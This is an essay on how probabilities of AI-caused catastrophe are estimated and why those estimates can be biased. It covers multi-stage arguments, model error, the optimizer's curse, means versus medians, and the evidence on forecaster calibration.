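Bentham's Bulldog thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident because several steps in their argument are controversial. He writes that even if each of five stages had a 90% chance of going wrong, all five would go wrong only 59% of the time. Being 95% sure of doom would require about 99% confidence at each stage. He denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy because he explicitly assumes at every stage that the earlier protections have failed.

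Harms replies that saying so is not enough. If ordinary training and every later method had both failed, alignment would be much harder than Bentham's Bulldog expects, and perhaps the people in charge would be more careless. Each failure should therefore lower the chance that the next safeguard works. If this reduced the chances of better methods and of a successful shutdown to 40% each, the final figure would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 7.8%, three times the original. Harms doesn't offer replacement figures like these, and the right correction could be larger or smaller.

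He also lists routes that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, or one hostile system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all others were safe. Humans might also gradually lose control as they compete with AI or give up more and more to keep pace. Harms acknowledges that Bentham's Bulldog had put the risk from misuse at 8%. That is about three times the 2.6% from the five-stage calculation, so the 2.6% figure leaves out most of this critic's p(doom).

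Adding up the probabilities of many routes can exaggerate the total risk, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, no two of which can happen together, and each has a true probability of 1%. The total is 10%, but someone who gives each a modest-sounding 3% will arrive at 30%. People rarely write out such a sum. More often they call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, and leave the inflated total implicit.

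Harms defends the book against the charge of overconfidence by distinguishing its claim from its authors' certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares became so pessimistic through years of searching for solutions, and a short book for the general public can't reproduce those years. He thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as they are has made an error. The distinction is reasonable, but readers can't check the authors' confidence, because the evidence for it is mostly in their experience.

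### Arguing by elimination

A failed search for solutions is one case of what *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, an essay on LessWrong, calls "exhaustive free association". Someone lists the possibilities that come to mind, rules each one out, and concludes that none are left. This reasoning is sound when the list is complete, as when mathematicians prove that a problem reduces to 523 cases and check every one. It also works fairly well for familiar tasks such as planning a party, but badly for events that nobody has experienced.

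The essay's AI example is a group of superforecasters who gave extinction a very low probability. According to the essay, they considered a pandemic, a nuclear war and chemical weapons, decided that none would kill everyone, and missed possibilities such as an AI whose factories heated the atmosphere to 150°C. One commenter suggested that they should instead have listed what humans need to stay alive, such as farmland and breathable air, and asked whether an AI could take each away.

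Another commenter, who had taken part in the tournament, disputed the story, saying that most of the superforecasters had not gone through a list of weapons, because they couldn't see how AI would become powerful enough to make that necessary. If so, they still drew a conclusion from failing to imagine something, but about an earlier step. A longer list of ways to kill people would not have changed their estimates much.

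An estimate that leaves out routes to catastrophe will be too low. Pessimists can make a similar mistake and get an estimate that is too high, by considering one proposal for making AI safe after another, finding a flaw in each, and concluding that nothing will work. How strongly a failed search suggests that no solution exists depends on how likely the search was to find one if it did exist. A researcher might start out believing that there is a 50% chance that a workable solution exists, and a 50% chance that years of work would find it if it does. After the search fails, the chance that no solution exists is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 67%. To become 95% sure, the researcher would have to believe that the search had about a 95% chance of finding a solution if one existed. That is hard to claim for a young field, in which people are still discovering what kinds of solution are possible.

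Adding "something else" to either kind of list would account for possibilities the list leaves out, but its probability would have to be a guess. Three routes at 0.1% each come to 0.3%, and adding 1% for routes nobody has thought of would more than quadruple the total. The listed routes give little indication of whether 1% is too high.

### Bias in the method and error in the answer

Someone with consistent beliefs should get the same p(doom) whether they list the steps toward catastrophe or the conditions for survival. For this reason, Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, asking, for example, how likely it was that nobody would be able to build the dangerous systems. He again reached about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

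The form of an argument can suggest whether its estimate is too high or too low, if we know something about how people choose credences. If people avoid extreme figures, as Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both suspect, a long chain of steps toward disaster will tend to produce an estimate that is too low. This counts against Pinker's complaint, because the people who most clearly reason in long chains, Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog, have much lower estimates than Yudkowsky, who refuses to reason this way. The complaint is a stronger objection to a forecaster who tells a long story and then gives the whole story a high probability.

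Nobody yet knows how well people judge the individual steps in a chain of assumptions. Every step after the first is a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one thing is if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialized AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining problems. Conditional forecasts are hard to check because they can't be scored if the condition never comes true.

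Carlsmith also mentions that his figures may be biased by the people he talks to most about AI. They are his friends and colleagues, and most of them became so because they worry about AI. Their influence may have raised all six credences, while the number of premises lowered the product. He tried to allow for both effects, but we can't tell from the calculation which was larger.

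## Errors in the estimate, selection of threats, and averaging

Carlsmith's 5% is the probability of catastrophe if his six premises describe the problem well and his credences are reasonable. The calculation takes both for granted, so it can't include the chance that he is wrong about either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind an estimate is sound. The argument supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if it is sound. The full probability is

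P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a scientific report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens adds only about one in a billion. A reader's estimate of the risk should therefore be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

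An allowance of one in a thousand for error in the estimate is probably too small. Journals in one large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Most retractions follow honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are not retracted.

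Ord and colleagues divide the mistakes an argument can contain into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation mistakes are also common enough to matter, and hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on the arithmetic. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three kinds of mistake, so one with a 99% chance of avoiding each has about a 97% chance of being sound.

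### Which way the correction goes

If an argument turns out to be worthless, a person has to fall back on roughly what they would have believed without it. P(X | not A) is therefore close to a prior, and the formula pulls the estimate toward that prior. Almost any prior is higher than one in a billion, so the correction raises an estimate that low. Ord and colleagues point out that it lowers extremely high estimates.

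Suppose a reader would put the risk from AI at 5% without any detailed argument, and gives each detailed argument a 60% chance of being sound. An argument for 95%, about where Shendruk placed Yudkowsky, would leave this reader at 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5%, or 59%. An argument for Fodor's 0.05% would leave them at about 2%. Averaging lowers the 95% estimate by more than a third and raises the 0.05% estimate about fortyfold.

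When the estimate is 10%, the fallback determines whether the correction raises or lowers it. The same reader would end at 8%, while one whose fallback was 20% would end at 14%. Ord and colleagues thought the correction hardly mattered for moderate risks and might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true when the argument is very reliable, as in physics. Arguments about AI have a much larger chance of being wrong, so the correction can be substantial. But we can't tell from model error alone whether a p(doom) of 10% is too high or too low.

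### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. One worry was that collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. The usual reply was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, often at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars we observe.

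An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, used this reasoning to put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it estimated.

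The safety argument did have a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than physicists had assumed, because nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in their study of natural extinction. The episode supports the warning that expert safety arguments can contain unnoticed flaws, but the corrected limit was lower than the original one, so the flaw did not overturn the conclusion that the risk was small.

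For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, most of the concern was about black holes. A 2008 safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three separate reasons not to worry:

1. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would decay almost at once.
2. If such black holes were stable, those made by cosmic rays could have passed harmlessly through the Earth only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests that stable ones could not do this.
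3. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each reason covers cases in which the earlier ones fail. Ord and colleagues praise this design, because several independent arguments are less likely to all fail than any one of them is, but they did not think the analysis should be the final word. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues knew of no substantive argument for a figure that low.

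This is a good reason to ask for more analysis, but weak evidence that the collider was dangerous. There is almost no evidence for any particular probability of disaster given a flaw. A physicist could reply that most flaws would affect only one of the three arguments, and that even if all three failed, the collider would still have to produce black holes. These points might well bring the figure below 0.15%, though someone would have to work them out. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, but this tells us very little about the risk, since a collider with a 1.5 in 10 million chance of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too.

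One objection is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if the pencil isn't dropped, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that a reader should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the corrected estimate of one in a million is right, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, which is only ten times lower than the corrected estimate.

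### Why the top-ranked threat tends to be overestimated

Allowing for model error raises very low estimates. A second kind of error inflates the estimates that attract the most attention, so allowing for it lowers them. The blogger titotal (2026) illustrates this with two threats in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The true probabilities are 0.25% for threat A and 1% for threat B. An evaluator estimates B almost correctly, at 1.1%, but overestimates A by a factor of eight, at 2%, which wrongly puts A at the top of the list.

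When threats are ranked by estimated risk, the risk of the top threat has probably been exaggerated, because overestimating a threat tends to move it up the ranking. This happens even if the evaluator is unbiased and errors are equally likely in both directions. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. A version of it occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Companies compensate by bidding less than their own valuation.

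To estimate the size of the effect, titotal simulated an evaluator who examines 100 threats. The true risks follow a power law with a minimum of one in 10 million, and the share of threats above any given level falls tenfold each time the level rises tenfold. Each estimate is the true risk multiplied by a random error, and about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. titotal then compared the highest estimate with the true risk of that threat, and repeated the process thousands of times.

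In a typical run, the top threat's estimated risk was about 1 in 100, but its true risk was about 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. It fell to about 1,000 when the evaluator examined only ten threats and rose to about a million with 1,000 threats. The size of the errors mattered even more. When two thirds of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true risk, instead of 100, the overestimate shrank by a factor of about 100. Even an evaluator who underestimated the average threat a thousandfold still overestimated the top one at least tenfold.

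The curse also inflates estimates of speculative threats more than estimates of well-studied ones. titotal ran another version in which half the threats were hard to judge and half were easier, with no difference in true risk between the two groups. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, although the well-studied threat was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. titotal suggests that someone who shared Ord's estimates but considered the AI figure much less certain could reasonably rank nuclear war first.

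### Objections to the factor of 50,000

The direction of the effect is well established, but its size depends on invented inputs. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, war deaths, asteroid impacts and many other hazards roughly follow one, at least over part of their range. But each of those power laws describes large and small events of the same type, and it's much less clear that a list of different threats, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, should follow one too. titotal calls this the part of the argument most likely to be wrong, and says the model doesn't justify a precise correction.

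A reader objected that the model includes almost no serious threats by construction. With titotal's settings, only about one threat in 100,000 has a true risk of 1% or more, so a list of 100 would include such a threat about once in a thousand runs. An estimate of 10% in that world is nearly always a mistake. Someone who thinks the real world contains a few serious threats has no reason to accept a correction calculated for a world with practically none.

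The simulated errors are also independent, whereas a real evaluator might overestimate every threat for the same reason, such as a general pessimism about governments. Shared errors like these don't change the ranking, so they weaken the curse, though they may make all the estimates too high. titotal acknowledges this and says that including correlations would probably reduce the effect.

Many people who state a p(doom) have never ranked a list of threats. titotal replies that interviewers ask them about AI rather than supervolcanoes because earlier thinkers ranked AI highly, and that people who share those thinkers' assumptions will probably share their errors. Shared errors could explain why different groups keep ranking AI near the top, whereas independent errors should put a different threat first each time. But the groups would also agree if AI really were one of the largest risks, and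 the simulation cannot show which explanation is correct.

The practical advice is easier to defend than the factor of 50,000. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, cut its estimate of the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on one trial. titotal could not find anyone who had similarly reduced an estimate of extinction risk, even though those estimates are not based on any trials.

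### The correction depends on a prior

The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse is itself Bayesian. An evaluator treats each raw estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior for threats of that kind. Because these estimates differ by factors of thousands, the evaluator can more easily work with the base-10 logarithm of the probability, which is −6 for one in a million and −1 for one in ten.

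Suppose the prior is a bell curve centered on −6 with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of threats have a risk between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. An analyst then estimates a particular threat at −1, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. For bell curves, each number gets a weight equal to 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, which is 1 for the prior and 1/4 for the estimate. The center of the posterior is

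(1 × −6 + 1/4 × −1) / (1 + 1/4) = −5.

The analyst said one in ten, but the posterior median is one in 100,000. The same calculation raises estimates that are below the prior. If the analyst had said one in a billion, or −9 on the base-10 log scale, the posterior median would be −6.6, or about one in 4 million. Correcting for the optimizer's curse and allowing for a flawed safety report both move estimates toward the prior in this way. This lowers p(doom), which starts above the prior, and raises the collider estimate, which starts below it.

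The corrected estimate then depends on the prior's center and spread. If the prior were centered on one in 100 instead of one in a million, the analyst's one in ten would become 1.6%. If it stayed centered on one in a million but had a standard deviation of 2, the result would be about one in 3,000. Nobody has a record of past threats from which to measure the center or the spread, so a critic who uses the curse to reduce p(doom) has to supply a prior that is as hard to defend as p(doom) itself.

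A small change in the shape of the prior can also have a large effect. Suppose that 99% of threats follow the original bell curve, but 1% belong to a separate group with a true risk of one in ten. An estimate of one in ten is about 14 times as probable for a threat from the dangerous group as for one from the bell curve, so the chance that a threat with that estimate is from the dangerous group rises from 1% to about 12%. That alone contributes a risk of 1.2%, which is more than a hundred times the average risk of about one in 12,000 under the plain bell curve.

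The correction is also meant for raw estimates. Someone who started from a sensible prior and updated it properly would have no reason to reduce the result again because it came out highest, since the prior would already have pulled down estimates that were too high by chance. People who state a p(doom) seldom say whether it is a raw estimate or one they have already adjusted. Ord or Carlsmith might have lowered an initial impression because it seemed extreme, and a critic who then applied the full correction would be counting the same doubt twice.

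### Means and medians

After allowing for error, a person often has a wide range of possible values for a risk but must still give one number. Suppose someone has a 90% credence that a risk is one in a million and a 10% credence that it is one in two. The mean is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or just over 5%. The median, which has half of the credence on either side, is one in a million. The mean is about 50,000 times the median, though both come from the same beliefs.

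If the question is how likely this catastrophe is, the mean is the right answer. It follows from the rules of probability, as does the formula for flawed arguments, which also averages over two possibilities. A fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens would be 5 cents. The median is unaffected by the dangerous possibility, and would still be one in a million if that 10% credence were attached to certain death.

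The mean can mislead when people use it to calculate risk over several years. Suppose the two figures in the example, one in two and one in a million, are constant yearly risks. The chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 5%, and compounding that figure would wrongly give a 40% chance over ten years. The real chance is about 10%, because a catastrophe within ten years is almost certain if the yearly risk is one in two and very unlikely if it is one in a million. After one year without a catastrophe, the credence in the higher risk would already have fallen from 10% to about 5%.

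The mean also doesn't show what further research could reveal. Alex Bates, whose estimate of AI risk depends on this distinction, gives the example of buying a house that might have faulty wiring. Suppose the average chance of a fire is 10% a year, but a builder says it is 50% if a particular electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before choosing between selling the house and doing nothing. A buyer who has to insure the house today, without finding out, should still use 10%.

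### How 18.7% became 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe once artificial general intelligence exists. He used an online survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Bates averaged the answers for each step and multiplied the averages, which gave 18.7%. When he asked the respondents directly for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%.

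He then kept the spread of the answers instead of averaging them first. A computer picked one person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six numbers. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results. (More exactly, Bates converted each probability to odds, multiplied the odds together, took the 5,000th root, using an approximation, and turned the answer back into a probability.)

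Bates argues that intuition misleads people here because high and low answers don't cancel when multiplied. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1%, and even an answer of 100% at the next step can't raise that. This is correct about a typical result, but it doesn't reduce the mean. Suppose there are only two questions, and half the respondents answer 10% to each while the other half answer 90%. The average answer to each question is 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. The four possible combinations of answers multiply to 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, and the mean of these products is also 25%. The low figures come from the choice of summary, since the median of the products is 9% and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 12.5%.

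The same thing happened with the survey, where the ordinary mean of the simulated results was 9.65%, about six times the headline figure. The 18.7% was higher still because Bates had also used geometric means of odds to average the answers to each question, which in this survey raised the product. If 5% of the possible cases carry a risk of at least 50%, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. So a person who believed Bates's distribution could not consistently give the catastrophe a probability of 1.6%.

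His method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the apparent absence of aliens. An average can mislead people about that question. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained 10 billion alien civilizations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a one-half chance of finding none. That average is a number of civilizations, whereas the average of several probabilities of a catastrophe is the chance of the catastrophe. Several readers of the essay raised versions of this objection.

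Bates describes the distribution, not the 1.6% figure, as his main result, and concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That can be true even if the overall probability is close to 10%, because the overall probability also includes the less likely worlds where the risk is much higher.

### Combining the opinions of different people

Geometric means have a better justification when they combine several forecasts of the same event. Suppose three equally good forecasters study the same evidence and give probabilities of one in ten, one in 100 and one in 1,000. If they differ only because each has misjudged the evidence by some random factor, the geometric mean, one in 100, is a sensible estimate. The ordinary mean is 3.7%, almost all of it from the highest forecast. But if the forecasts correspond to three equally likely theories, exactly one of which is true, 3.7%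 is the right credence.

Suppose someone thinks their probability of winning a game is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A bet that gains $80 for a win and loses $20 for a loss has an expected profit of $5 at 25% and an expected loss of about $11 at 9%. Since the two possibilities really are equally likely, the person should take the bet.

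The spread in Bates's survey probably had both causes, because some respondents may have misjudged a step while others had a different theory of AI. This makes either method of averaging debatable, and the geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers. Removing extreme answers, as a reader suggested, raised it from 1.6% to about 7%.

Mixing different people's answers also discards any correlation between each person's own answers. In the example with answers of 10% and 90%, if each person gives the same answer to both questions, the only products are 1% and 81%, and their mean is 41% instead of 25%. Bates lists this sensitivity to correlated answers among the main weaknesses of his method. In the survey, this correlation seems to have mattered less than the choice of average. When he multiplied each respondent's own six answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, the result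 was still only 2.3%. The same people had averaged 23.2% when he asked them for the overall risk directly. Splitting the question into steps may have lowered their estimates, as Yudkowsky would expect, or they may have failed to multiply when they answered the direct question.

### The humble cosmologist

Averaging can also produce an alarming forecast from someone who has no idea what the probability is. In a thought experiment by titotal, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist says he doesn't know, but when pressed for numbers, he gives a 1% credence that the probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% credence that it is between one in ten and certainty. The average of this distribution is about 1 in 230, and a headline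 then reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

The journalist calculated the mean, 1 in 230, correctly. About nine tenths of it comes from the highest range, 10% to 100%, to which the cosmologist gave the same weight as each of the others. He protests that his median was 10⁻⁵⁰, but if he really has a 1% credence that the danger is in that highest range, he can't also believe that it is negligible.

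He probably never believed that. He spread his credence evenly because this felt like the most modest way to express ignorance, but the mean depends heavily on the lower limit, and he had no more reason to choose one limit than another. If he had stopped at one in 10 billion instead of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the same even spread would have given a mean of 1 in 23. If he had continued down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have given about 1 in 2,300.

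titotal doubts that the mean is the right summary in such cases, partly because it appears to reward claims that nobody can disprove. Switching to the median would avoid the headline, but it would also hide a danger that someone had good evidence for taking seriously, as in the example with a 10% credence in a risk of one in two. A better response is for the cosmologist to ask whether he has any reason to put 1% on the highest range. If he would be astonished to learn that the true risk was 30%, he should give that range far less than 1%, and the mean will fall almost in proportion.

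## Calibration as the remedy, and why rare events resist it

The cosmologist had no practice with small probabilities, and had never found out how often the things he considered 1% likely actually happen. Defenders of numerical forecasts think that practice and feedback can teach people this. Their argument runs:

1. People can learn to be calibrated.
2. Scoring forecasts shows who has learned and who hasn't.
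3. Forecasters who do well on one set of questions tend to do well on others.
4. The numbers these forecasters give for catastrophes therefore deserve trust.

The claims about learning and scoring hold up well on ordinary questions about politics and economics, but they are much harder to defend for events with a probability of 1% or less.

### How researchers score forecasts

To measure calibration, researchers group a person's forecasts by the stated probability and count how often the events in each group happened. If a forecaster gave 200 events a probability of about 10% and 50 of them happened, those forecasts were too low.

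A calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters where it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

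The Brier score measures both abilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 40% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016 scored (0.4 − 0)², or 0.16, because he stayed. If he had lost it, the score would have been (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. The weather forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25, and the other forecaster scores a perfect 0.

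The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. Statisticians call both scores proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best average score when they report what they really believe. But the two scores treat very small probabilities differently, as the table shows for an event that happens.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
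|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of one in 1,000 and one in a million. Saying 0.1% when an event has a 1% chance worsens a forecaster's expected score by the same amount as saying 50.9% about a fair coin. The logarithmic score penalizes the first mistake almost 90 times as much as the second.

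*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which average Brier scores, where lower is better, mislead. Of 100 questions, half are about events with an even chance and half are about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the others, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but does somewhat better on the even ones, and averages about 0.1. The second forecaster would win the tournament, and people might then ask them about extinction, even though the first is better at predicting rare events.

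*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible that then happens. Some scholars would also penalize underestimates of existential risks more than overestimates. Karger and his co-authors object that this would reward people for exaggerating. They would rather collect unbiased forecasts and let policymakers decide afterwards how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

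### The record on ordinary questions

Tetlock began by studying professional experts, in a project that ran for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that participants rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. Each rating was between 0 and 10, and the three had to add up to 10. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, reports that 284 experts made 82,361 predictions, and that about 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened.

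The scale had no step between 0 and 1, so an expert who thought an event had a 4% chance would have had to round down to 0. But rounding can't explain why 15% of the events rated 0 happened. The experts were too sure that these events would not happen, which is the opposite of the mistake critics see in high estimates of p(doom).

Later forecasting tournaments gave more encouraging results. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community, sponsored them from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the Good Judgment Project, which won every year. The project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, including changes of leader, international negotiations and pandemics. Its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.

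Trained volunteers learned to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case, to average estimates from different sources and to watch for overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues list this training as one of five reasons for the project's success. The others were finding talented people, putting forecasters in teams, grouping the best ones together and combining the forecasts with a good formula. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said the project had attracted better forecasters than its rivals, but that this was not its biggest advantage.

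The top 2% of forecasters, whom the project named superforecasters, stayed accurate year after year. If they had just been lucky, most of them would have fallen back toward the average the following year. They also used small differences in probability well, since their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%. One of those researchers, Jeffrey Friedman, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. This is the best evidence in these studies that good forecasters can tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk.

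Individuals are often overconfident, but an average of many people's forecasts tends to be too cautious, because each person knows only part of what the group knows. The project therefore raised the averaged odds to a power, which usually pushed the forecast closer to 0% or 100%. A power of 2, for example, would turn an average of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) into odds of 1 to 361, or about 0.3%. The project could choose the power that worked best on past questions, but nobody can do that for human extinction. Most people who estimate p(doom) have also read the same arguments, so their average may not need the adjustment.

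AI systems now make forecasts too, and their calibration varies widely. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found every model overconfident. The confidence of the best, Claude Opus 4.5, differed from its accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with almost 40 for a version of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Every model except Claude scored worse than uninformed guessing. These models are no longer the newest, and Alexander reports that specialized systems now match the best human forecasters, which suggests that good design can overcome much of the problem.

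*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found that a model estimating its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry was poorly calibrated but had some ability to rank them. It gave 87 conjectures an average chance of 62% but resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always saying 50%. However, it resolved three of the eight conjectures it rated in the eighties and only two of the 42 it rated in the fifties. Someone choosing which problems to work on could have used its ranking and ignored its probability estimates. A similar forecaster of catastrophes might rank the threats correctly while greatly overestimating the probability of each.

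### Whether skill carries over

The tournaments included few questions about rare events. In the second year, 44 superforecasters made predictions about 123 events, of which 23 (nearly one in five) happened, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). The questions also had short deadlines, whereas most forecasts of existential catastrophe cover decades.

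*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts for up to 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The researchers chose outcomes that change slowly but not too rarely. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

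When specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. Their average Brier score was also lower (0.034 against 0.057), mainly because they were better at telling which countries would go nuclear. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated. But on border changes, specialists were no more accurate than anyone else.

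This shows that some people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, which is more than many skeptics expected. But the study was small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they picked fairly easy questions about a fairly calm period. The specialists' success also depended on the subject, so trusting a forecaster's view of AI requires evidence of skill in forecasting AI, or at least something similar.

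Forecasters in the study overestimated the risk of nuclear proliferation and tended to underestimate border changes. They also raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should give it a 41% chance over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower long-term estimates than this calculation implies. If people make the same mistake about AI, their estimates for the century will be too low relative to their estimates for the next few years.

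The evidence about AI is also mixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a comparison of forecasts of AI benchmark scores. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. So general forecasting skill did not fully make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. This doesn't show that superforecasters underestimate the risk of catastrophe, since a person can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

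Karger and his co-authors propose having forecasters practice in simulated worlds, where they could make many forecasts below 1% and see the results. This could teach them how rarely a one-in-1,000 event should happen, but it may not improve their forecasts of real catastrophes. Karger and his co-authors note that a century of research has shown how hard it is to get people to apply what they learn on one task to others that differ only superficially.

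### Forecasts of sudden events

An AI catastrophe has no scheduled date, unlike an election, and people seem to forecast the two kinds of event differently. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) compared 775 events on Metaculus that had a fixed date with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. The first group included who would control the US Senate after an election, and the second included whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge to Crimea before 2024.

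When forecasters gave a probability of 25%, events with fixed dates happened 23.2% of the time, close to the forecast. Events with no fixed date, which could happen at any time, happened only 17.1% of the time, so those forecasts were too high by almost half.

Hoga and Lehmann blame how the site rewards forecasters. If a sudden event happens early, forecasters who expected it get their points at once, while those who doubted it must wait for the deadline. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and would happen early if at all. Under Brier scoring, a forecaster who values an early reward 20% more than a late one would do best to report about 23%.

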